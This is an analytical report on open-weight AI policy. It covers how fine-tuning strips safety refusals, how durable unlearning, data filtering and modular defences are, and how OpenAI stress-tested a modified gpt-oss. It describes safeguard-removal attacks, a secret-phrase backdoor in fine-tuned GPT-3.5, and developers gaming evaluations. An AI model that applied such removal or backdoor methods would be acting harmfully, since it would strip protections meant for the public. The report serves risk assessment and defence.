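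Even with the limit, at least one attack worked on each of the 21 models, including the five with extra defences against tampering. The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers, and every model's highest score was above 0.74. None of the 21 had more than 8 billion weights, but in preliminary tests a 32-billion-weight Qwen model reached 0.86 and a 70-billion-weight Llama reached 0.93. Both scored higher than their 8-billion-weight relatives under the same attack.

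People who want a model without safeguards don't have to remove them themselves, because one skilled person can do it and post the result for everyone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and it identifies highly motivated malicious actors as the concern. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

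Hadley (2026) included two such models in *Guardrails Under Test*, a pilot study for Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation he directs. Both were available from mainstream model repositories, and his team did not have to remove any safeguards itself. One complied with 89 percent of requests for help with terrorism and the other with 100 percent. Two models are a small sample, but the 27 models in the study fully refused 57 percent of requests overall.

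The evidence is thinnest for the largest models. Hadley cites an experiment that removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, but warns that at this scale the outcome is uncertain and the model may get worse. When he wrote in July, nobody had publicly established whether the same method would work on Kimi K3, its larger successor.

### What a download leaves behind

System-level safeguards, such as filters and account monitoring, are separate programs that run on the company's computers. Because they are separate, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute could disable them in American closed models when comparing those models with Kimi K3 in July, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. An ordinary customer of a closed service cannot switch them off, but someone running a downloaded model decides which other programs to run with it. A developer can publish a good filter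 alongside its weights, and Casper and colleagues think this is valuable for users who want one, but anyone else can leave it out.

Developers also cannot withdraw a faulty update to an open-weight model in the same way as one to a closed model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that it had become excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not have rolled back in the same way.

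Most people will still use a model as large as K3 through a hosting company, but Hadley calls its size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". A host in a permissive country could offer a version with the safeguards removed to anyone with an account.

### Closed models can lose their safeguards too

The case for treating open weights differently looks weaker if fine-tuning also removes safeguards from closed models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, accepts that removal is easy and cites a finding by the UK institute that it takes a few dozen examples and only minutes. But he points out that the 2023 experiments removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 as well as Llama, and that most commercial providers offer fine-tuning. He argues that restricting open weights therefore "misses the target" because it leaves the underlying weakness in place.

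In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) defends testing open models against some opponents' objection that it would be pointless because bad actors will strip out whatever safeguards the testers approved. MacCarthy replies that fine-tuning and distillation can remove safeguards from closed models too, and that nobody treats this as a reason to leave the safeguards out.

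Refusals in closed models are fragile. Hadley found them "shallow and uneven", and the two safest models in his pilot were Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. In June, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards without access to its weights.

A company that fine-tunes a model for a customer keeps the resulting weights on its own machines. It can inspect the customer's training examples first, filter the fine-tuned model's answers, and delete the model if something goes wrong. It can also decline to offer fine-tuning for its most dangerous models.

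In the 2023 experiments, OpenAI's fine-tuning service let through all 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted. GPT-4 flagged every one when the researchers used it to check them, so a stricter check was possible. But neither GPT-4 nor any other checking system they tried flagged a set of ten innocuous-looking examples, and fine-tuning on those raised GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate to 87.3 percent.

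Adding safety examples to the customer's data helped more. A hundred of them reduced the rate of harmful answers after the openly harmful training from 91.8 to 23.0 percent, still far above the original 1.8 percent. The operator of a closed service can add such examples to every fine-tuning job, but someone training a downloaded model can leave them out. Testing the finished model can also miss harmful behavior. The researchers trained one version of GPT-3.5 that seemed almost as safe as the original in an ordinary test, but gave harmful answers 63.3 percent of the time when a request included a secret phrase.

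Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them, so that the company could improve the service for everyone. Meta could have improved its next Llama, but not the copies of Llama-2 that people already had. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) concludes that removal is "far cheaper and irreversible when weights are public". The claim about cost is doubtful, since removing the safeguards through OpenAI's service cost less than 20 cents, but the claim about irreversibility is much stronger and is the one that matters for a release decision.

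Distillation is harder for a closed developer to control. It leaves the original model and its safeguards untouched, but produces a second model whose weights belong to whoever trained it. The developer can watch for the mass querying that distillation requires and block the accounts involved, but once the copy exists, the developer has no more control over it than Meta has over a downloaded Llama.

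### Removing a refusal and adding a skill

Removing a model's refusals gives users access to what it has already learned, and the training examples only have to make the model comply. Teaching it something new takes more data, money and expertise. To teach it virology, for example, someone has to find or write enough correct examples to cover the subject, then check what the model has learned. A novice who needs the model's help to build a weapon would struggle to do any of this, but a government laboratory or a well-funded group might manage it.

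Consistent with this distinction, Casper and colleagues report that filtering whole fields of science out of the training text left gaps in knowledge that resisted later tampering better than safeguards made by filtering for simple tendencies such as toxicity. They also warn that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal sufficiently laborious.

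The second premise therefore holds for trained refusals, at least in the models researchers have tested. If a model is safe because it lacks a skill, the premise holds only for people who have the resources to add that skill.

Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from trying to develop exploits, according to Hadley, so a misuser would have had no refusal to remove. Yet TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that in 41 tasks involving the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target. The strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 of the 41 on average. Because K3 was already trying, removing its safeguards would not have closed that gap, and someone would have had to improve its hacking ability.

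## Whether safeguards can be made to last

The second premise of the veto argument would be false if developers could build safeguards that survive modification. Researchers have tried erasing dangerous knowledge from a finished model, training the model to withstand tampering, keeping dangerous material out of the training data, and confining what the model learns from that material to parts the developer can delete before release. Most of this work relies on the fact that adding knowledge that a model lacks is harder than removing its refusals, which can cost cents.

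### Unlearning

Unlearning is further training that makes a finished model perform badly on a chosen subject while leaving its other abilities intact. One common method changes the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Training pushes these numbers towards a random pattern when the text concerns the chosen subject, and otherwise keeps them as they were. A related method, circuit breaking, changes the numbers that harmful text produces so that they no longer resemble the original ones.

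These methods work well until someone changes the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested circuit breaking on models with 6.9 billion weights, using multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. It lowered the models' scores and even stopped them from using an answer given in the prompt. But the protection quickly failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of ordinary encyclopedia articles. An attacker would therefore need no biology data to undo it.

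Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They tested an unlearning method that trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the forbidden text, and fine-tuning on about half a million tokens reversed most of the effect. Unlearning probably suppresses knowledge without deleting it, so further training only has to undo the suppression.

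### Training against simulated attacks

Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model's safeguards withstand attacks on its weights. The best-known method, TAR, dates from 2024. During training, a program fine-tunes the model on harmful data, as an attacker would, and measures how much of the forbidden behavior returns. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would restore less of that behavior, and repeats the process many times.

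Inventors of such defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, each of which is one update to the weights. But a review by Casper and colleagues, which Hossain and colleagues cite, found that the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison, partly because two other teams had found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

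A defence that held against the attacks its inventors simulated can fail when an attacker changes how fast the model learns or which examples it sees. Hossain and colleagues therefore searched through 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. TAR was among the five hardened models that failed, and the researchers attacked the weights its inventors had published. They also found that the papers introducing TAR and three rival defences had no measure of safety in common, so nobody could compare their claims.

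A developer's own durability figure is therefore weak evidence for a regulator, because it shows that certain attacks failed, but a stronger one may exist. O'Brien and colleagues describe their own tests as only a lower bound on the worst case.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Data filtering is meant to keep a model from ever acquiring dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on all the text and others on a filtered version. A program searched each document for keywords linked to dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. More than 90 percent of documents contained too few of these words to need further review. A small classifier could then read the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training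 data. This screening took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about 8 percent of the total in the main phase of training. The researchers accepted that they were throwing away a lot of harmless text.

The researchers measured the effect of filtering with a public set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46 percent by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing. After removing questions that models could guess from the answers alone, they still found a large difference between filtered and unfiltered models. In a harder format, where models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss in the filtered models' general abilities.

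The filtered models resisted an attack of 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times what the defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles, which had undone circuit breaking, did not restore the missing knowledge.

Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

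O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right passage could read it without the model's help. That is reasonable for their test, where each answer was in a single abstract. It is less reassuring for a frontier model that can search for papers, compare them and work out a plan, because the user may need help with those tasks.

Filtering has also worked less well elsewhere. Casper and colleagues report that it was ineffective in one test of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and that filtering out a niche scientific topic has been less durable than filtering out a whole field. They find it hard to tell why results differ because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they removed it.

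### The price of restoring the knowledge

The computing for ten thousand steps is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter at under $100, provided the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model.

Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiments on protein language models, which learn from sequences of protein building blocks much as a chatbot learns from text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, the effect of a mutation. Developers usually publish the weights, and the developers of two open biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, removed viral data from the training set as a safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion weights on data without viral proteins. This made the largest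 model worse at predicting viral proteins and the effects of mutations in them, but barely changed its performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance and cost between $47 and $79 in computing.

These prices leave out the cost of finding and preparing the data. That cost is small for viral proteins, since most of the sequences are public, but it could be much larger for text about weapons. O'Brien and colleagues report that the harmless biology questions and documents they used, together with companion sets on other subjects, had cost over $200,000 to produce. They suggest that a dataset for a real attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. Nobody has established how good such a dataset would have to be, so the cost of data is the least certain part of any estimate.

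Restoring the knowledge may take more computing in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery took three to six times as much computing at 3 billion weights as at 650 million. If the cost rose in proportion to size, recovery in a model with a trillion weights would take roughly $16,000 to $26,000 of computing. This crude calculation extrapolates from small protein models to a language model hundreds of times larger, but it suggests that size would deter a hobbyist more than a well-funded group.

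Developers might make safeguards still harder to undo by making a model worse at the forbidden subject during training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried this in *DETER* at the Swiss university EPFL, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They discarded the fifth of the training text most concerned with medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the discarded documents to make the model worse at predicting them.

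The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical text an attacker needed to make each model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Method | 113 million weights | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out whole documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering out individual medical tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
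| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, suppression multiplied the attacker's work by 20, while unlearning increased it by about half. Yet 2 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train that model. Suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep. In a longer attack, suppression lost its advantage over token filtering on medical questions.

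Plain document filtering failed after 100,000 tokens in this experiment, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood 305 million. The two teams used different subjects, models and goals for the attacker. Glarou and Jaggi measured when a model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues measured how well it could answer test questions. A claim that a safeguard withstands some number of tokens therefore means little unless it specifies which ability the attacker is trying to restore, and to what level.

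### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including people developing vaccines. Modular training is meant to avoid this by storing knowledge of each sensitive subject in a separate part of the model. Roland and colleagues, most of whom work at the company AE Studio and two of whom work at Anthropic, call their version GRAM. Each layer of the model contains a large shared block and a small block for each sensitive subject.

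When training reaches a virology paper, the program switches on the shared part of the model and a small block for virology. It updates the virology block every time but the shared part only some of the time, so most virology-specific knowledge collects in the virology block. On general text, the program trains the shared part, sometimes with a randomly chosen small block switched on, so that the model learns to work with or without these blocks. After training, the developer can delete the virology block and keep the rest.

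The researchers tried this on a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. With a subject's block deleted, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model trained without the texts on it. Fine-tuning restored the subject about equally in both models. One training run produced a range of models that would have taken five runs with filtering.

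GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training data by subject. A filter lets unlabelled virology papers through as general text, and the whole model learns from them. In GRAM, the virology block seems to absorb much of the knowledge in those papers. On the forbidden subjects, the models trained on filtered data matched an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through its training, while GRAM matched one 60 percent of the way through. The difference could matter in practice, since nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

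In Anthropic's July statement on open weights, Amodei cited this work as a possible way to make open models safer. A developer could offer the complete model to vetted laboratories through a closed service and publish the weights without the virology block. An examiner could then pass the open release because it lacks the dangerous ability. But the open model would be weaker than the closed one, so critics could still say the test had prevented the open release of the complete model.

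GRAM is also a long way from use in a frontier model. The largest version had 5 billion weights, and the researchers trained only one model at that size. They don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Their simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens, and they expect a better-equipped one to recover part of the deleted ability. Since GRAM lasted about as long as filtering in their tests, it probably shares filtering's vulnerability to larger attacks.

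### Why hacking is harder to leave out than biology

Roland and colleagues trained their cybersecurity block on research papers, while the shared part of the model learned from a large collection of ordinary computer code. Deleting the block removed much of what the papers had taught, but the model kept what it had learned about programming. The researchers measured how well the model could predict cybersecurity papers but did not test whether it could break into a computer.

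To find a vulnerability, a model has to read code, work out what the program does with unexpected input, and notice where this differs from what the programmer intended. Someone fixing an ordinary bug does the same. Writing an exploit is also programming, and defenders often write one to confirm that a flaw is real. A developer could leave hacking manuals and collections of past attacks out of the training data, but a model that programs well could work out much of their content. Removing the underlying skill would mean removing the ability to program, which is one of the main reasons people use these models.

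Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as in offensive and defensive security. Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily.

Dangerous biology depends more on particular facts, such as how a virus behaves or which laboratory technique works. These facts appear in a small share of the world's text, and a model can't easily deduce them from general knowledge. In the protein experiments, models that had not seen certain viral families did not learn to predict them well from others. A developer can therefore leave much of the dangerous biology out of the training data and still sell a capable assistant to programmers, lawyers and most scientists.

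Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data would hurt virologists most, since they need the same facts to study disease. Keeping that knowledge out may also become harder as models improve. Casper and colleagues ask whether models that learn more from each document will need stricter filters, and whether they could piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless text that passes a filter.

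### What a regulator could credit

A rule could give credit only for safeguards that nobody can remove. Enough fine-tuning can undo every known safeguard, so none would qualify. Every open model above the capability threshold would fail, however much work its developer had done, and the second premise would be true by definition.

Regulators have not required closed models to have perfect safeguards. The US government let Fable 5 return even though its new classifier did not stop every attempt at the known attack. One reason to ask more of open-weight models is that Anthropic can update its classifier when someone finds a new attack, while a developer cannot update copies of a model that others have already downloaded. This justifies a wider margin of safety for open models, but it does not justify requiring their safeguards to be unbreakable.

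A rule could instead credit a safeguard for increasing the resources an attacker needs by a stated amount. The number of fine-tuning steps would be a poor measure because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. Computing alone is also a low barrier at the model sizes tested so far. The rule would have to count the data and expertise an attacker needs, and a filter would deserve little credit where the data it removed is freely available.

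An attacker also has to pay to remove a safeguard only once, because the modified model can then be shared. If removal costs $50,000, the safeguard might protect the public only until someone with that much money posts a modified copy. A regulator would therefore have to require safeguards that cost more to remove than the best-funded person or group likely to share the result could afford, even if the main concern is novices.

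*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, observes that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. This favours a cost standard for the largest models, because fewer people could modify them. It is less reassuring if one of those people works for a government or a well-funded criminal group.

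### Biology, cyberattack and loss of control

For biology, the second premise is weaker than critics of mandatory testing assume, but it still holds against a capable attacker. Attackers can quickly undo refusal training and unlearning. Data filtering can leave a novice with a model that lacks the relevant facts and no easy way to collect and check the data needed to restore them. An experienced group could probably restore them, or supply the information in the prompt. The *Deep Ignorance* models were also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and the result on gpt-oss suggests success at small scale may not carry over to a large commercial model.

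For cyberattack, the premise holds almost completely. Trained refusals don't last, and nobody has shown how to remove a model's hacking skill while keeping its programming skill. An open model that is poor at hacking may pass a test because it falls below the threshold, but it has no lasting safeguard against someone who improves its hacking. The same difficulty probably applies to automated AI research, the fourth danger on Amodei's list, since that work also draws on programming and general reasoning.

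Loss of control depends more on how a model tends to behave than on what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise facts, which come from a small set of documents, but cannot reliably remove tendencies, which a model can pick up without specialised knowledge. A developer may train a model to accept correction and stay within its instructions, but further training could change that, even by accident. This does not clearly make open release more dangerous, however. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, and said they would add it if such evidence appeared.

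## How to test a model that others will modify

Since others may remove a published model's safeguards, examiners have to decide whether to test the model as the developer plans to publish it or to modify it first, as a misuser might. The third premise of the veto argument is that they will modify it first. OpenAI voluntarily tested a modified version of its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, and then released the weights.

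### What a test of the shipped model measures

The shipped version of gpt-oss did well on ordinary safety tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, avoided unsafe answers at least 96 percent of the time in every category of a standard test. It did about as well when evaluators added a known jailbreak to the requests. On a harder set of realistic conversations, its scores ranged from 69 to 97 percent. It refused to answer a set of detailed questions about making biological weapons, so it scored about zero on them.

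OpenAI then trained the model a little further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. After more training in biology, it scored above the expert mark of 20 percent on the weapons questions. If OpenAI had tested only the shipped model, it would have recorded a score of zero, even though the model already had most of the knowledge.

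Testing the shipped model is still useful, because most people will never modify it. The results help predict how the model will behave for a hosting company's customers, and how often it might give a harmful answer by accident. They are little help in predicting what someone determined to misuse it could do. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests of modified models, developers have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards.

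Tse and colleagues recommend assessing a closed model as its provider runs it, with refusals and monitoring in place, and an open model by what a well-resourced group could extract from its weights. Both tests measure what a misuser can get, which answers critics who might object that examiners would be judging closed models with their safeguards on and open models with them off. By the same reasoning, if a closed model's operator lets customers fine-tune it, examiners should also test fine-tuned versions.

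### Worst-case capability

A model's worst-case capability is the highest score that any modified version of it could reach on a test of dangerous ability, given a stated budget of money, data and skill. If S(m) is the model's score after modification m, and B is the budget, then:

C(B) = the maximum of S(m) over all modifications m that are possible within B

The modifications include fine-tuning the model, editing its weights, connecting it to tools such as a web browser, and letting it attempt a task many times. Leaving the model unchanged also counts as a modification, so the worst-case score is never lower than the shipped model's score. A larger budget allows more modifications, so it can raise the worst-case score but never lower it.

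Evaluators can try only some of the possible modifications, so the highest score they find is a lower bound on the worst case. If four modified versions of the model score 30, 34, 41 and 38 percent, evaluators report 41 percent, but a fifth might have scored 55. Casper and colleagues point out that trying every combination of attack settings would take too much computing, and that researchers do not yet know which ones they can safely skip.

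A high score shows that the model can do the task, but a low score may only mean that the evaluators did not find the right modification. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

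The score is also an imperfect measure of danger, because a model that answers questions about laboratory work may still give little useful help to someone doing it.

### How OpenAI modified gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the OpenAI experiments. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

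The OpenAI team imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of a million dollars or more. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build an equally good model from scratch. The team took the attacker's role in biology and cybersecurity. It left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from the company's threshold and further fine-tuning seemed unlikely to change that.

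The team relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes. For biology, the team gave the model a web browser and trained it on public and internal sets of biology questions. In early experiments, it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. The team also trained the model to stop refusing requests.

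For cybersecurity, the model practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. It had a browser and common hacking tools. The team blocked websites that contained the solutions and held back the professional-level challenges for the final test.

OpenAI tested whether the modified model reached "High" capability under its safety policy. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI mainly compared the model with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below High. The table shows how the modified versions of gpt-oss did on OpenAI's own tests.

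| Test | Expert mark | Modified gpt-oss against experts | Modified gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological weapons | 20% | Above | Below |
| Hands-on biology knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two marks | About equal |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Below |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below |
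| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | None | No comparison | 3 points below |
| Attacks on a simulated network, without hints | None | No comparison | Both scored zero |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the modified model did about as well as o3 on these tests, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with a browser. So whether gpt-oss was weaker than o3 in biology depended partly on which tests were used.

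Fine-tuning helped much less in cybersecurity. The shipped model had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. The model also rarely found anything useful with the browser. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up too early. Other methods, including having the model choose the best of several next steps, added no more than four percentage points.

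Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. A well-funded group could afford that many attempts while searching a private copy of some software for flaws, but so many failures on someone else's live system would probably attract attention.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. For example, it added training data on protocol errors and built the test with unpublished protocols, which the model could not have seen online.

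METR (2025) describes the limits of its review. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI had METR remove one reference to an earlier draft of the study, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

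METR's main remaining concern was the pass mark, and it asked OpenAI for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgement. It later said that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them. The reviewers could therefore help OpenAI strengthen the attack, but they could not check whether the model had passed.

The missing criteria mattered because so much of the evidence depended on one skill, debugging laboratory protocols. METR noted that o3 had already beaten the expert marks on three of four biology tests and missed only the one on published protocols. One reviewer recommended dropping that test from OpenAI's thresholds because it covered real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it gave a warning no other test did. The modified gpt-oss fell short of experts on both versions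 of the protocol test, which supports OpenAI's conclusion. But a future model that learned to debug protocols would lose the clearest evidence in its favour.

### Why gpt-oss passed

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either field, even after the fine-tuning. OpenAI also found that other open models already did about as well on most of the biology tests, so releasing gpt-oss would add little risk. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

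OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals before testing it, so the model's safeguards were not the reason it passed. OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved the text from several biology sources. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose developers had not made the same cut. The pass depended on gpt-oss lacking certain skills, and on the attacker, tests and threshold that OpenAI chose.

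A stronger model could have failed the same test. In July 2025, a few weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI began treating its closed ChatGPT agent as High in biology. It could still offer that system to the public with safeguards. If OpenAI had wanted to publish the weights of an equally capable model, a worst-case test against the same threshold would have counted against release. Wallace and colleagues wrote that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and that releasing them safely would probably require new methods.

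The gpt-oss study therefore shows that an open model can pass a worst-case test, but not that a 2026 frontier model could, and o3 is no longer a useful stand-in for the frontier.

### Choosing the attacker in advance

OpenAI itself chose which hypothetical attacker to test against. In a mandatory test, that choice could decide the result, because an examiner could fail almost any open model by assuming a large enough attacker budget, and a developer could get almost any model through by assuming a small enough one.

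Zhang found little agreement among companies about whom they are guarding against. Of twelve developers with published safety policies, four described no attacker for biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Several others used terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. The start-up Magic was unusually precise, describing a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars of computing. Leading open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published nothing of the kind.

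Zhang's remedy is threat-actor profiling, in which evaluators describe the attacker before they begin testing. A profile records the attacker's skill with AI, knowledge of the dangerous subject, organisation, equipment, money and time, each on a scale of four or five levels. The scale for money, for example, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million. Zhang compares the method to medical trials, where researchers commit to an analysis plan before seeing the results.

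One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology researcher who works alone in a university laboratory, with less than $1,000 and up to six months. This person already knows the biology, so evaluators should test whether the model helps with planning. Another is a group of five criminals who have $50,000 to $1 million and want to carry out a cyberattack within a week. They know less about their targets, so evaluators should test how well the model provides that knowledge.

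Neither of them could afford the fine-tuning that OpenAI simulated, which Zhang puts at between $1 million and $10 million. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, according to research that Zhang cites. But Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $69 million in today's money on its sarin programme.

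A test of an open model needs to consider more than one user profile. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. Since people can share modified models, the person who pays for a modification may not know the person who misuses the model. A realistic test would give the modifier a large budget, then measure how much the modified model helps someone with very little money or skill.

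Someone who modifies a model may not intend harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss heavily for its own research and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI treated this case as outside the scope of its test. Such a start-up could have better data than most terrorists, so a test that considers only malicious modifiers may assume too few resources.

A sensible upper limit on the attacker's budget is the cost of building an equally capable model from scratch, since anyone who could afford that does not need the published weights. OpenAI's assumed attacker falls just short of this limit, which makes it a reasonable starting point for a regulator. The limit would have to fall as building such a model gets cheaper.

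### Who pays for the test

A worst-case test costs far more than asking the shipped model a set of questions. To simulate an attacker with a million dollars of computing, evaluators may have to spend about as much. They also need specialists to write training data and test questions. OpenAI had its own training software, a stronger model to generate examples, and biologists with doctorates to set the expert baseline.

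The largest developers could afford such tests, and the 2026 proposals mostly cover only them. But a government evaluator like CAISI, with its budget of $15 million, could pay for only a handful. It would probably have to let developers attack their own models and then check their work.

That arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because a developer who makes a weak attempt to modify its own model gets a better result. Tse and colleagues recommend that auditors of open models have full access to the weights and the model's internal workings. A regulator could then repeat part of the attack, or ask another team to try a different one. The regulator would also need to see the training data the developer used in its attack, since poor examples can make an attack fail.

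### Making the dangerous version

To run a worst-case test, evaluators have to create the model they are worried about. Wallace and colleagues did not release their modified versions of gpt-oss and described the training only in general terms. Anyone who stole such a version would get a model that does not refuse requests and has had extra training in dangerous subjects. A law that required several outside laboratories to make their own versions would create more places to steal one from.

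Evaluators can reduce this danger by using harmless substitutes. Most of OpenAI's biology tests used ordinary laboratory problems, and its hacking exercises contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. But the safer the training material, the less certain evaluators can be that they have reached the worst case.

The danger also justifies some secrecy, since a detailed account of the fine-tuning could help an attacker repeat it. But it is a weaker reason to hide the pass mark. A regulator could publish the failing score without the questions or the training recipe, so developers would know before training a model what score they had to stay below.

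### No second test after release

People can get more out of the same published weights as the tools they use with them improve. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple software to connect gpt-oss to its tools, and they acknowledge that more elaborate software that divides a task among several copies of a model might have raised its scores. Zhang cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that models succeed at more cyber tasks when evaluators let them generate more text, so earlier tests with tighter limits had underestimated what an attacker could do. A model that passes a test in January might fail the same test in December with better software and cheaper computing.

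Tse and colleagues recommend retesting when a developer makes a material change to a model's training, tools or manner of release. For an open model, a retest after publication can only warn defenders and inform the next release. An examiner could allow for this before release by assuming a larger budget than any likely attacker has today, but would have to guess how much larger.

Opening access in stages lets a developer learn more about a model before giving up control of it. The Chinese developer Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then customers got access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the weights last. But ordinary customers of a service cannot do everything that someone with the weights can. Casper and colleagues discuss letting people fine-tune a model on the developer's machines before release, with few restrictions on the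 data they use, so that the developer can see what they try to make.

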